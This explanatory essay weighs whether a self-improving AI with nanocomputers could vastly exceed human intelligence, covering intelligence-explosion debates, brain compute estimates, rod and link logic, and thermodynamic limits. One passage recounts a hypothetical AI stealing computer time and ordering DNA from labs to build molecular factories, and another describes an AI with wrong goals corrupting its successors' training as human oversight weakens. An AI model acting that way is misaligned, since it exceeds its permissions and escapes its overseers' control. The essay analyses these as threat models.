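# Could a self-improving AI with nanocomputers become vastly more intelligent than humans, and what might limit it?

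## What does the argument claim?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical burst of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and each improved system does that work better than the one before. Advances that would otherwise take years would then arrive in months or less. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965, and philosophers, economists and AI researchers have disagreed ever since about whether it could happen. One version of the idea concerns a machine with far more computing hardware than a brain, perhaps made of nanocomputers, which are proposed computers with atomically precise working parts a few nanometres in size. The questions are whether such a machine could redesign itself until it surpassed humans by as much as humans surpass chimpanzees, and, if so, whether that would take weeks or generations.

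Someone can believe that a self-improving AI could become vastly more intelligent than humans, but that this would take generations. Much of the literature doesn't separate the question of whether it could happen from how fast, and several famous disagreements are only about the speed.

### Terms

In this debate, intelligence means the ability to reach goals across a wide range of problems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses a formal version of that idea, the Legg-Hutter score, as a reference point. The score is a weighted average of an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose. A task's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, so simpler tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate the score for a real system, but it puts all minds on one scale,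 which extends past humans to an ideal agent that no computer could fully implement.

On that scale, Genewein and colleagues mark two rough points. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence outperforms large groups of human experts at nearly everything. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers instead sets the bar at a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. None of these measures has a unit, so it is hard to say when one gap "matches" another.

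A machine could outdo people by thinking faster, by running as many copies at once, or by thinking better, so that it solves problems a human could not solve even with unlimited time. Each advantage needs separate evidence. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, estimates the advantage in speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a human. This estimate covers only speed, and it assumes that somebody has already found a program that does what human thinking does. Chalmers does not count an increase in speed as an increase in intelligence.

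Raw computing power is the number of elementary operations a machine can do per second, whatever program it runs. The usual unit is the FLOP/s, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts.

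### The case for a vast gap

The argument has four premises.

1. A machine can have far more raw computing power than a human brain.
2. Given suitable software, more raw computing power produces more intelligence.
3. The machine can improve its own software, and then the hardware on which it runs.
4. Nothing halts this improvement near the human level.

If all four premises hold, the machine's lead over humans could grow as large as humans' lead over chimpanzees. This comparison also serves as evidence for the second premise, since humans and chimpanzees have brains of broadly similar design but very different abilities.

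The third premise covers a long chain of events, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes one version. An AI first rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on far more computers, neither of which requires a new chip factory. Now more intelligent, it works out how to predict the shapes of proteins. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories, which then make much faster processors. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, already predicts protein structures, but no molecular factories have followed. Protein prediction was evidently not the only obstacle, though the scenario also assumes an AI with far more general intelligence than AlphaFold, which has superhuman skill only in this domain.

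Yudkowsky defended the fourth premise in an interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He argued that humans are roughly the least intelligent creatures that could have built a computer, because if less intelligence had sufficed, an earlier ancestor would have built one. The human level would then be the minimum needed to build computers, which gives no reason to think it is also a ceiling. He added that if human designers could not make machines better than themselves, work on chess programs should have brought diminishing returns once the programs passed the best humans, and it did not. Both points count against a barrier exactly at the human level, but they don't rule out one somewhat higher, and chess is a narrow test.

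No premise on the list mentions time.

### The case for a slow climb

The reply to the argument grants that the machine may think very quickly and asks what it must wait for.

1. Beyond some point, further gains in intelligence require better hardware.
2. Better hardware requires new factories, tools and experiments.
3. These run at the speed of physical processes and of the people who carry them out.

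The AI's intelligence would therefore rise slowly, even if it eventually became very high. The reason is a bottleneck, an input or step that limits the speed of the whole process however much the others improve. For example, an AI that can design a chip in a second must still wait months for a factory to make it.

The first of these premises matters, though critics often leave it unstated, because if better software alone could take an AI from human level to far beyond, slow factories would delay only what came afterwards. Self-improvement through software is also much faster than through hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a lab can put an improved AI system to work on its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically waits on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.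 They therefore concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone.

Software research also has physical needs, however. Genewein and colleagues remark that AI is not an "armchair science", because training runs and experiments would still take time, energy, money and computing power even if every researcher were automated. The third premise is weaker about people than about physics, since robots might in time replace the technicians, but physics limits how fast a chemical reaction runs or a crystal grows.

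### From Good to the 1998 exchange

In the original argument, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design a better one. He wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make."

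Good's passage gives a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but not how much better or when. Improvements that keep shrinking could continue forever and still add up to very little. When Chalmers rebuilt the argument as a sequence, from human-level AI to AI beyond the most intelligent human to superintelligence, he added the timing himself. In his version, each step follows "soon after" the last, meaning within decades, provided that nothing such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention intervenes. He also distinguished Good's intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, and either could happen without the other. In a speed explosion, an idea the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, faster computers would design their successors in ever shorter times.

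In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He called this event the "singularity." Five years later, to test the idea, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, and a two-week open debate on an email list followed (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

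The philosopher Max More, one of the thirteen, was sure in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998) that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that drastically superhuman AI would follow at once. He allowed that speeding up a human-level mind would be easy but, borrowing an example from Vinge, noted that a dog that thinks very fast still cannot play chess. A very fast human-level mind would still have a limited imagination and limited powers of long reasoning, and it would still have to run experiments, wait for results and work with slower minds. He also pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and study cognition in large research communities, yet had not raised themselves to a higher level. He thought that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

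More's second doubt was that even a superintelligence that arrived suddenly would need money, the cooperation of others and physical changes, all of which take time. He made one exception, if full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appeared first. This exception is relevant to a superintelligence that already has nanocomputers, because someone must have solved much of the manufacturing problem beforehand. In the same set of *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected superintelligence and nanotechnology each to lead fairly soon to the other, since nanotechnology would make it easy to get hardware beyond the human equivalent. But he also thought that without superintelligence the design problems would be huge, and that several years would pass before nanotechnology made most things.

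Yudkowsky called More's first doubt the best objection anyone had raised, and *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) answers it by relating power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the raw computing available to the AI, and efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets from a given amount of power. Together they determine intelligence, which in turn raises efficiency because a smarter AI can better optimise its own code. In the short run, power stays fixed or has a ceiling. It jumps only when the AI becomes able to advance technology, for example by improving circuits or helping with nanomanufacturing.

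Yudkowsky attached no numbers to the relation, but a simple series can illustrate it. Suppose that each unit of intelligence gained yields enough new efficiency to produce a further *g* units. A first gain of one unit then leads to a total gain of 1 + *g* + *g*² + … units. If *g* stays at 0.5, the total levels off at 2, and if it stays at 0.9, at 10. If *g* stays at 1 or above, the total keeps growing until something else limits it. The series gives the total gain but not how long it takes, since a round of improvement might take an hour or a year.

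More in effect claims that *g* is small near the human level, and Yudkowsky conceded that he "could be right." Yudkowsky wrote that the process could stall, "quite possibly exactly at human intelligence levels." He noted that all humans operate at much the same level, which might mark a bottleneck for minds in general.

Yudkowsky nevertheless expected otherwise, for two reasons. First, human brains do not design themselves. A genetic program wires them, so the human plateau shows where that program got stuck and reveals little about a mind that can rewrite its own architecture. This also answers More's point about cognitive scientists, who can study their brains but cannot edit them. Second, an AI with human abilities would also have a computer's. Yudkowsky pictured the chess champion Garry Kasparov with the chess computer Deep Blue inside his head, able to check a million moves in a fraction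 of a second. He expected the worst stall to come earlier, before the AI understood its own architecture, and estimated the longest delay at about ten years. The first reason is stronger because it removes the evidence for a barrier at the human level, but it provides no evidence for a large *g*. The essay's subtitle, "A Series of Educated Guesses", is fair.

Neither man had measurements of AI systems that do AI research, but some are now available. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, whose AI systems did 1% of its research and development work in March 2026 and 26% by August, with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues think the resulting productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

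### How high and how fast

During the 1998 debate, Hanson separated the question of what AI might eventually achieve from the question of how soon. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) granted that it is hard to limit what humanity's descendants might achieve, including superhuman AI, over a billion years of improving their technology. But he thought it was radical to claim that such AI would appear within a few decades and then transform itself within a few years. He and Yudkowsky debated rapid self-improvement again online in 2008, and their book collects that debate.

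In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky sorted opinions by the predicted return on reinvested intelligence. He labelled this return *k*, after the number that determines whether a nuclear chain reaction grows. If *k* is below one, self-improvement peters out. If it is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy. If it is far above one and reinvestment is quick, the result is an intelligence explosion. He warned that this spectrum combines several independent variables, including time. The middle case might reach as high a level as the third, only later.

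A superintelligence would still be bound by the laws of physics, and some problems cannot be solved with any feasible amount of computing. Genewein and colleagues stress that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. These limits may be far above human ability, and Chalmers thought it unlikely that human thinking comes anywhere near them.

Chan and colleagues give three reasons why the risk of catastrophe depends on how fast AI improves as well as how intelligent it becomes. First, fast improvement leaves less time to notice errors, avoid dangers and build defences. For instance, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Second, human oversight would weaken, because people who no longer do the research lose the opportunity and expertise to find faults, and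 an AI with the wrong goals could corrupt the training of its successors. Third, power could become concentrated, because a state or company with a modest lead might turn it into a decisive one before rivals, courts or legislatures could respond. Slower improvement to the same level would carry many of the same dangers but leave more time to deal with them. Chan and colleagues treat all this as uncertain. AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it was superhuman in general, and even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments and supply chains for specialised materials held it back.

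## How much more computing power than a brain could a machine have?

The argument that AI could become vastly more intelligent than humans starts from the premise that a machine can have far more raw computing power than a human brain. Nobody has measured the computing power of a brain or a nanocomputer. Researchers estimate the brain's by working out how many arithmetic operations a computer would need to do the same work, because the brain doesn't perform operations that an instrument could count. The figures for nanocomputers come from engineering calculations, because nobody has built one. The solid measurements are of the brain's power consumption, the performance of existing chips and some of the physics that constrains both.

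### How much computing does a brain do?

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do every cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than thirty experts. He was looking for a sufficient amount, which may be far more than the minimum. He compares the problem to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. An engineer can work out how many bricks would do the steel's job, but can't tell from the steel bridge how few bricks would span the river.

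Neurons communicate by sending electrical spikes across junctions called synapses, and the main estimate counts those events:

brain FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses (10¹⁴ is a one followed by fourteen zeros). Each synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, but the brain could not supply enough energy for all of them to do so. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

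The number of FLOP per spike is much harder to estimate. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can reproduce that with one addition. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 FLOP per spike, in case real synapses are more complicated. His best guess was that learning, which changes synapse strengths, would not push the total outside that range. Multiplying the low estimates gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

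The range could be too low if the processes inside a neuron matter more than this model allows. Neural networks that predict the output of real retinal cells imply 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, whereas the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated about 10⁹ by counting only edge and motion detection. The range could also be too high, because counting a machine's smallest parts exaggerates what it computes. Carlsmith tried his own method on Nvidia's V100 graphics chip, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about a billion clock cycles a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the chip's actual 10¹⁴.

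As a cross-check, he took an image-recognition network that needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture and calculated the computing power it would need to process ten pictures a second, the rate at which people can recognise them. He then scaled this up using guesses about what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much better human vision is. The results ranged from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He admitted that he had made up some of the factors, so the agreement with the synapse count is weak support. Neuroscientists cannot yet do much better. They have had a wiring diagram for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions.

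In the comparisons below, one "brain-equivalent" means 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, though the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. The brain's power consumption is much better known, at 10 to 20 watts. Effortful tasks use only about 5% more energy than rest, according to research reviewed by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues (Quanta Magazine, *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, 2025). At 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, a brain performs the equivalent of about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule.

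### Existing chips already exceed a brain in FLOP/s

Nvidia rates its B200 AI chip, announced in 2024, at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and the chip draws about a kilowatt. That is more than the middle estimate for a brain, but it takes fifty times the power. The B200 performs about 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, a twentieth of the estimate for the brain. The V100, from 2017, performs about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule.

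A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and companies now build AI data centres on that scale. A gigawatt used entirely for such chips would supply 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 2.5 million brain-equivalents. A real site would supply less, because cooling and networking also use power. Even if a brain needed 10²¹ FLOP/s, the most Carlsmith thought plausible, such a site would match two brains. So the first premise does not depend on nanocomputers, provided the machine can use vastly more power than a brain.

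Besides FLOP/s, a computer running a brain-sized network needs enough memory to hold it. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and roughly 5 bits to record the strength of each, the network would fill something like 60 to 600 terabytes. *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay Jacob Cannell posted on the online forum LessWrong, argues that this makes it much easier to use extra computing power on present hardware to run more copies of the network than to run one copy faster. A 2021 graphics chip could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at low speed but had less than a thousandth of the memory. Holding the network would take about a thousand chips, which could then run about a thousand copies of it at once. Adding more chips adds more copies, but each copy still runs at about brain speed.

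### Rod logic

The best-known design for a nanocomputer is mechanical. In engineer Eric Drexler's rod logic, which Freitas (1999) describes in detail in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, tiny rods slide back and forth inside a solid housing, and each rod's position represents a 0 or a 1.

1. An input rod slides to one of its two positions, which sets its value.
2. An output rod crosses the input rod at a right angle. Both rods carry knobs.
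3. If the input rod's knob stands in the path of the output rod's knob, the output rod cannot move. If the path is clear, it can.
4. A clock mechanism then pulls on the output rod through a spring. The rod slides or stays put, and its position is the result, which can serve as the input to the next gate.

An output rod crossed by two input rods can move only if neither of them blocks it. This arrangement can serve as a NAND gate, depending on where the knobs sit and which position counts as a 1. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NAND gates alone are enough to build any logical function.

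Drexler's rods would be about 1 nanometre wide, and a gate would take up about 16 cubic nanometres. His benchmark computer has a million gates and 10,000 registers (cells that each store one bit) in a cube about 400 nanometres on a side, smaller than most bacteria. It would perform about 10⁹ operations a second on about 60 billionths of a watt, which is on the order of 10¹⁶ operations per joule. If one operation counts as one FLOP, as Freitas roughly assumes, that is about 200 times the brain's efficiency on the middle estimate and several thousand times the B200's.

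Mechanical parts are slower than electronic ones. Electrical signals can approach the speed of light, while a push travels along a diamond rod at about the speed of sound in diamond, roughly 10 kilometres a second. Freitas expected that nanoelectronic devices might switch a thousand to ten thousand times faster than mechanical ones. A single rod-logic computer would also have millions of times less computing power than a B200. But a great many would fit in a small space and use little energy, which suits work that can be split into parallel parts.

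All these figures are calculations. The closest physical demonstrations that Freitas lists are much simpler. In 1996, researchers made a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres across and moved it back and forth with the tip of a microscope. That year, a team at IBM Zurich also slid single carbon-60 molecules along a grooved copper surface like the beads of an abacus. These experiments show that molecular-scale parts can hold positions that represent numbers, but they do not test Drexler's speed or energy figures.

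### Links and joints

In *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018), Merkle, Freitas and colleagues proposed a design with only two kinds of part, stiff bars and the pivots that connect them, and no sliding rods.

Two upright bars of equal length stand on fixed pivots, and a third bar joins their tops. The frame can lean to the right like a parallelogram, so upright can mean 0 and leaning can mean 1. A "lock" is two such frames connected by another bar, which is the same length as the uprights and starts parallel to them. Either frame can lean, but not both at once. When one leans, the connecting bar tilts and is no longer parallel to the other frame's uprights. The other frame then jams if pushed, because its top would have to move along two different arcs at once.

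The machine computes by combining locks with "balances". A balance is a bar with a pivot at each end and one in the middle, and each end connects to a different lock. The machine first sets the data by leaning a frame in one of the two locks, which jams the half of that lock connected to the balance. It then pushes the middle of the bar. The jammed end cannot move, so the other end does, and the data therefore determines which path the motion takes. Merkle and colleagues show how to combine locks and balances into NAND gates and memory cells. A four-stage clock moves data from one cell to the next.

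The parts stay connected and only rotate, which avoids most sliding friction. In the molecular version, the bars would be stiff carbon structures and each joint would turn on single chemical bonds. Merkle and colleagues modelled part of a gate atom by atom, with 120,695 atoms in a block measuring 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres, but nobody has built it. They also described a hobbyist version made with 3D-printed bars and bolts on pegboard.

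The energy figures for link logic start from the drag on one joint. A joint that turns through about one radian would lose a calculated 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules each time if it ran at 100 million cycles a second, and a whole lock would lose about ten times that. One joule would therefore power about 4 × 10²⁵ lock movements. A 32-bit multiplier in ordinary electronics has roughly 20,000 to 30,000 transistors. If a FLOP in link logic took some 40,000 lock movements, one joule would be enough for about 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred thousand times the rod-logic figure.

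This estimate counts only drag. Merkle and colleagues conservatively assume that half of the block's mass swings back and forth at up to 6 metres a second. At that speed, the moving mass has a kinetic energy of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, nearly a million times the loss from drag. The machine would have to recover almost all of that energy on every swing, as a pendulum does, and pass it back through the clock. Losing even a thousandth of it would eliminate most of the advantage over rod logic.

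### The Landauer limit

The link figure also conflicts with a basic law of physics unless the machine computes in an unusual way. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, and Drexler's register makes that minimum easy to derive.

The register stores a bit as the position of a small ball in a closed chamber, with a barrier separating the "0" half from the "1" half. To erase the bit, the mechanism lowers the barrier, so that the ball can be anywhere, and a spring-driven rod then squeezes the ball into the "0" half. The ball jostles about because of heat, so it pushes back like a gas with a single molecule. Its pressure is *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *V* is the volume open to the ball. The work needed to halve that volume, done slowly, is

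W = ∫ (kT/V) dV, taken from V₀/2 to V₀, = kT ln 2

The ball has no more energy afterwards than before, so all of this work becomes heat. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the heat is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The result holds for any mechanism, because the laws of motion never merge two different physical states into one. When a machine resets a bit that could have been 0 or 1 to 0, the surroundings must become more disordered to compensate, so at temperature *T* the machine must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat into them. Experiments support the theory. Carlsmith cites a 2012 test of the limit by Bérut and colleagues, who used a microscopic particle in a trap with two wells.

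A FLOP on two *n*-bit numbers produces one *n*-bit number, so a machine that discards the inputs erases at least *n* bits. Real multiplier circuits also discard intermediate results. Hänninen and colleagues estimated in 2011 that the most efficient of these designs erases about 8*n*² bits, which is 512 bits for 8-bit numbers and 8,192 for 32-bit numbers. At the Landauer limit, a 32-bit multiplication would use about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so one joule would be enough for about 4 × 10¹⁶ of them.

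Rod logic comes close to the minimum energy needed to erase bits. Its gates lose very little, about 1.3 × 10⁻²³ joules per cycle, because blocking a rod does not erase anything. A million gates running at 10⁹ cycles a second would use about 13 billionths of a watt. If each of the 10,000 registers in Drexler's design erased one bit per cycle, the erasures would use about 29 billionths of a watt, roughly half of the design's total of 60 billionths. Making the rods slide more smoothly would therefore not save much power.

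At 10²¹ FLOP per joule, by contrast, each FLOP uses 10⁻²¹ joules, about a third of the energy needed to erase a single bit. The link design can reach that efficiency only by using reversible computing, which erases almost no bits.

A reversible gate loses no information, so you can always work out its inputs from its outputs. Adding 58 and 23 is irreversible if the machine keeps only the sum, 81, but if it also keeps the 23, it can recover the 58. Merkle and colleagues show how to build a Fredkin gate from locks and balances. This gate has three inputs and swaps two of them if the third is 1, so a second pass restores the original values. Their memory cells are also reversible, because running the clock backwards moves the data from outputs to inputs.

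Saving every intermediate result soon fills the memory. The physicist Charles Bennett found a way to avoid this. The machine computes an answer, copies it, and then runs the whole computation backwards, which returns the memory that held the intermediate results to its blank starting state. Only the answer and the original input remain. This takes extra memory and running time, which the physicist Jess Riedel described to Carlsmith as modest for large computations.

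The hardware also has to lose very little energy, and how much it loses depends on its speed. In link logic, drag rises in proportion to speed, so a machine running at half the speed loses half as much energy on each operation. Merkle and colleagues conclude that such a machine could do arbitrarily many operations per joule if it ran slowly enough. Michael Frank, a leading researcher on reversible computing, told Carlsmith that this trade-off between energy and speed was the field's biggest challenge.

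### Brain-equivalents per watt and per gigawatt

The table puts the designs side by side, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each brain-equivalent.

| Design | FLOP per joule | Brain-equivalents per watt | Brain-equivalents per gigawatt | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 5 × 10¹³ | 0.05 | 50 million | Measured power, estimated FLOP/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 × 10¹² | 0.0025 | 2.5 million | Manufacturer's rating |
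| Rod logic, with erasure | 10¹⁶ | 10 | 10 billion | Calculation |
| Link logic, reversible | 10²¹ | 1 million | 10¹⁵ | Calculation from drag alone |

Rod-logic nanocomputers running on a gigawatt would have the computing power of about ten billion human brains, more than the number of people alive. This is only a comparison of hardware. It doesn't show whether anyone has the software to run ten billion minds, or what the extra computing would achieve.

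Whether an irreversible nanocomputer would hugely outperform a brain per watt depends on how much computation the brain does, which is uncertain by a factor of ten thousand. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it already gets 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP from each joule, and rod logic is only about twice as efficient. If it does 10¹³ FLOP/s, rod logic is 20,000 times as efficient. The reversible design would be about 200,000 times as efficient as the brain even at the high estimate, but it depends on more optimistic engineering assumptions.

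### Removing the heat

Drexler's computer would release about 10¹² watts of heat per cubic metre, or a megawatt per cubic centimetre. A cubic centimetre packed solid with these computers would supply about ten million brain-equivalents of computing power, but it would vaporise at once without cooling. Freitas describes a coolant that flows through branching channels at close to the speed of sound.

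A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* calculated that water moving at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres would remove 400 megawatts of heat if it warmed from 0 to 100°C. On the same assumptions, removing one megawatt would take a cross-section of about a quarter of a square centimetre, or a quarter of the face of the one-centimetre block. The channels would need more area than this in practice, because water flows much more slowly through narrow channels. Designers could instead spread the computers out, which makes cooling easy but lengthens the distance signals have to travel.

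Heat density therefore limits how compact a machine can be, and so how fast a single mind could think, but not the total amount of computing, which depends on the power supply. By rough arithmetic from Freitas's figures, fast rod-based memory would hold about 10⁷ bits per cubic micrometre, so the synaptic strengths of a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would fit in a cube less than half a millimetre across. Running this brain ten thousand times faster than a human one would take 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which would require a kilowatt of power and about a cubic millimetre of processors. A mechanical signal would cross that cubic millimetre in about 100 billionths of a second, a ten-thousandth of the time the quickest nerve signals take to cross a human brain. Signal delay would thus limit the machine to about the same speedup as its processors would, and the need to cool a kilowatt in a cubic millimetre would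 probably force it to be larger and slower.

Reversible link logic would hardly have this problem. If each lock lost 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶ joules per movement and ran at 100 million cycles a second, a volume completely filled with locks would release about 0.4 watts of heat per cubic centimetre. But if the machine did not recover the kinetic energy of its parts, it would release nearly a million times as much.

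### Would the parts work?

Heat makes every atom vibrate, so critics of mechanical nanocomputers ask whether a rod a few atoms wide could hold a definite position. A part held by a spring of stiffness *s* jitters by about √(*kT*/*s*). Merkle and colleagues calculated a sideways stiffness of 13 newtons per metre for a single molecular joint, which gives a jitter of about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature. A diamond rod 1 nanometre wide and 100 nanometres long has a similar stiffness along its length, so its jitter is similar too. The knobs have to move something like a nanometre, about fifty times as far. Quantum uncertainty adds only about 0.001 nanometres for such a rod, because the rod is heavy by the standards of quantum mechanics. Jitter grows with the square root of a rod's length, so long rods would become unreliable. Noise therefore constrains the design but does not rule it out.

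Drag is a more open question. Merkle and colleagues took their friction figure from an analysis of an isolated joint, and they acknowledge that closely packed joints could interact and lose more energy. An earlier experiment found such interactions in arrays of molecular rotors on a surface. The links also connect each joint to its surroundings. Merkle and colleagues reply that the design could be adjusted to compensate, for example by stiffening the joints or offsetting those at the two ends of a link by 60 degrees, so that less energy goes into pushing each joint over the small barriers in its rotation. Losses could also be a hundred thousand times higher than they calculated before link logic lost as much energy as rod logic. But their calculation leaves out the clock, and nobody has measured a working gate.

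Surface chemistry is another risk. At this scale a large share of the atoms are at a surface, and a bare carbon surface has unused bonds that would readily stick to whatever touched them. In the molecular design, 33,100 of the 120,695 atoms are hydrogen, which can cap those bonds. Capped surfaces would still need protection from stray reactive molecules, because a single one in the wrong place could block a rod. The energy figures therefore depend on clean, exact manufacture, and they don't show whether anyone can achieve it.

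Some researchers also doubt that mechanical logic would work in large systems. *Turing complete mechanical processor via automated nonlinear system design* (2019) lists the link design among recent proposals that handle only trivial computations, need complicated shapes or mixed materials, and have no straightforward path to scale. Merkle and colleagues had already addressed part of this, the concern that forces would build up along a chain of gates. Their clock isolates each cell, so a force meets a locked lock after at most two cells. That resolves the mechanical concern on paper, but nobody has yet shown how to get from one lock to a billion.

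### Is the brain already near the limit?

If a brain already computes about as efficiently as physics allows, the large factors in the table must be wrong or must rely on unproven technology. In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that the brain was about a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Cannell tried to refute this, and thought the answer mattered for the speed of takeoff. If the brain is far from the limit, AI that matches it could go on to improve its hardware perhaps a millionfold, but if the brain is close to the limit, AI would match it only when hardware had almost stopped improving.

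Cannell's argument starts from the energy needed to compute reliably. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy for erasing a bit slowly, with no allowance for errors. A bit has to stand out from thermal noise, and by the formula he uses, a bit energy of 0.1 electronvolts still produces an error about 1% of the time. (An electronvolt is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and the Landauer limit at room temperature is about 0.018 electronvolts.) Reliable high-speed switching takes about 1 electronvolt, some fifty times the Landauer limit. He then applied this energy to wires, counting it once for each nanometre a bit travels, and found that his prediction matched the measured energy use of wires on chips. The same method gave up to about 1 watt for the brain's wiring. For synapses, he calculated that an analogue multiplication with 8-bit precision needs around 100,000 charge carriers, which adds another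 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain uses about 10 watts, which would then be within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply by the pseudonymous author DaemonicSigil, disputes the physics at each step. A machine may need 1 electronvolt to hold a bit securely, but it can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only *kT* ln 2 has to become heat. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. A computer also doesn't have to multiply in analogue, and DaemonicSigil argues that an 8-bit digital multiplication needs less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's estimate.

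Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, "the kind that humans know how to build now", and that these waste all the energy of each bit. He conceded that he should have stated this qualifier more often. He agreed that reversible machines could eventually do better, but doubted that they would ever be practical at room temperature.

The disagreement over the energy needed for one multiplication shows how much depends on that qualifier. DaemonicSigil's 0.32 electronvolts covers only the two input numbers, so it is too low for existing circuit designs. With the 512 erasures of the multiplier that Hänninen and colleagues studied, the limit is about 9 electronvolts. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier has about 3,000 transistors, and if each wasted 1 electronvolt, the total would be about 3,000 electronvolts, not counting the wires. So Cannell's estimate is reasonable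 for a machine that throws away the energy of every switch, but hundreds of times too high for one that recovers it. Rod logic and link logic both recover it, through springs, flywheels and clocks, so his limit does not apply to them, though his doubt about whether anyone can build such machines still does.

Outside opinion is split in the same way. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a 2023 forum post, found the reply unconvincing because it relied on exotic reversible machines, which Cannell had excluded from the start. Physicists whom Carlsmith consulted were more inclined to think that the brain is wasteful. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert pointed out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, and he expected this to be very far from the theoretical limit. In Open Philanthropy's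 *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. Energy measurements support them, since a typical spike in the cortex releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times *kT*. This overstates the gap because one spike reaches thousands of synapses, but dividing by 10,000 still leaves at least a million *kT* per synapse.

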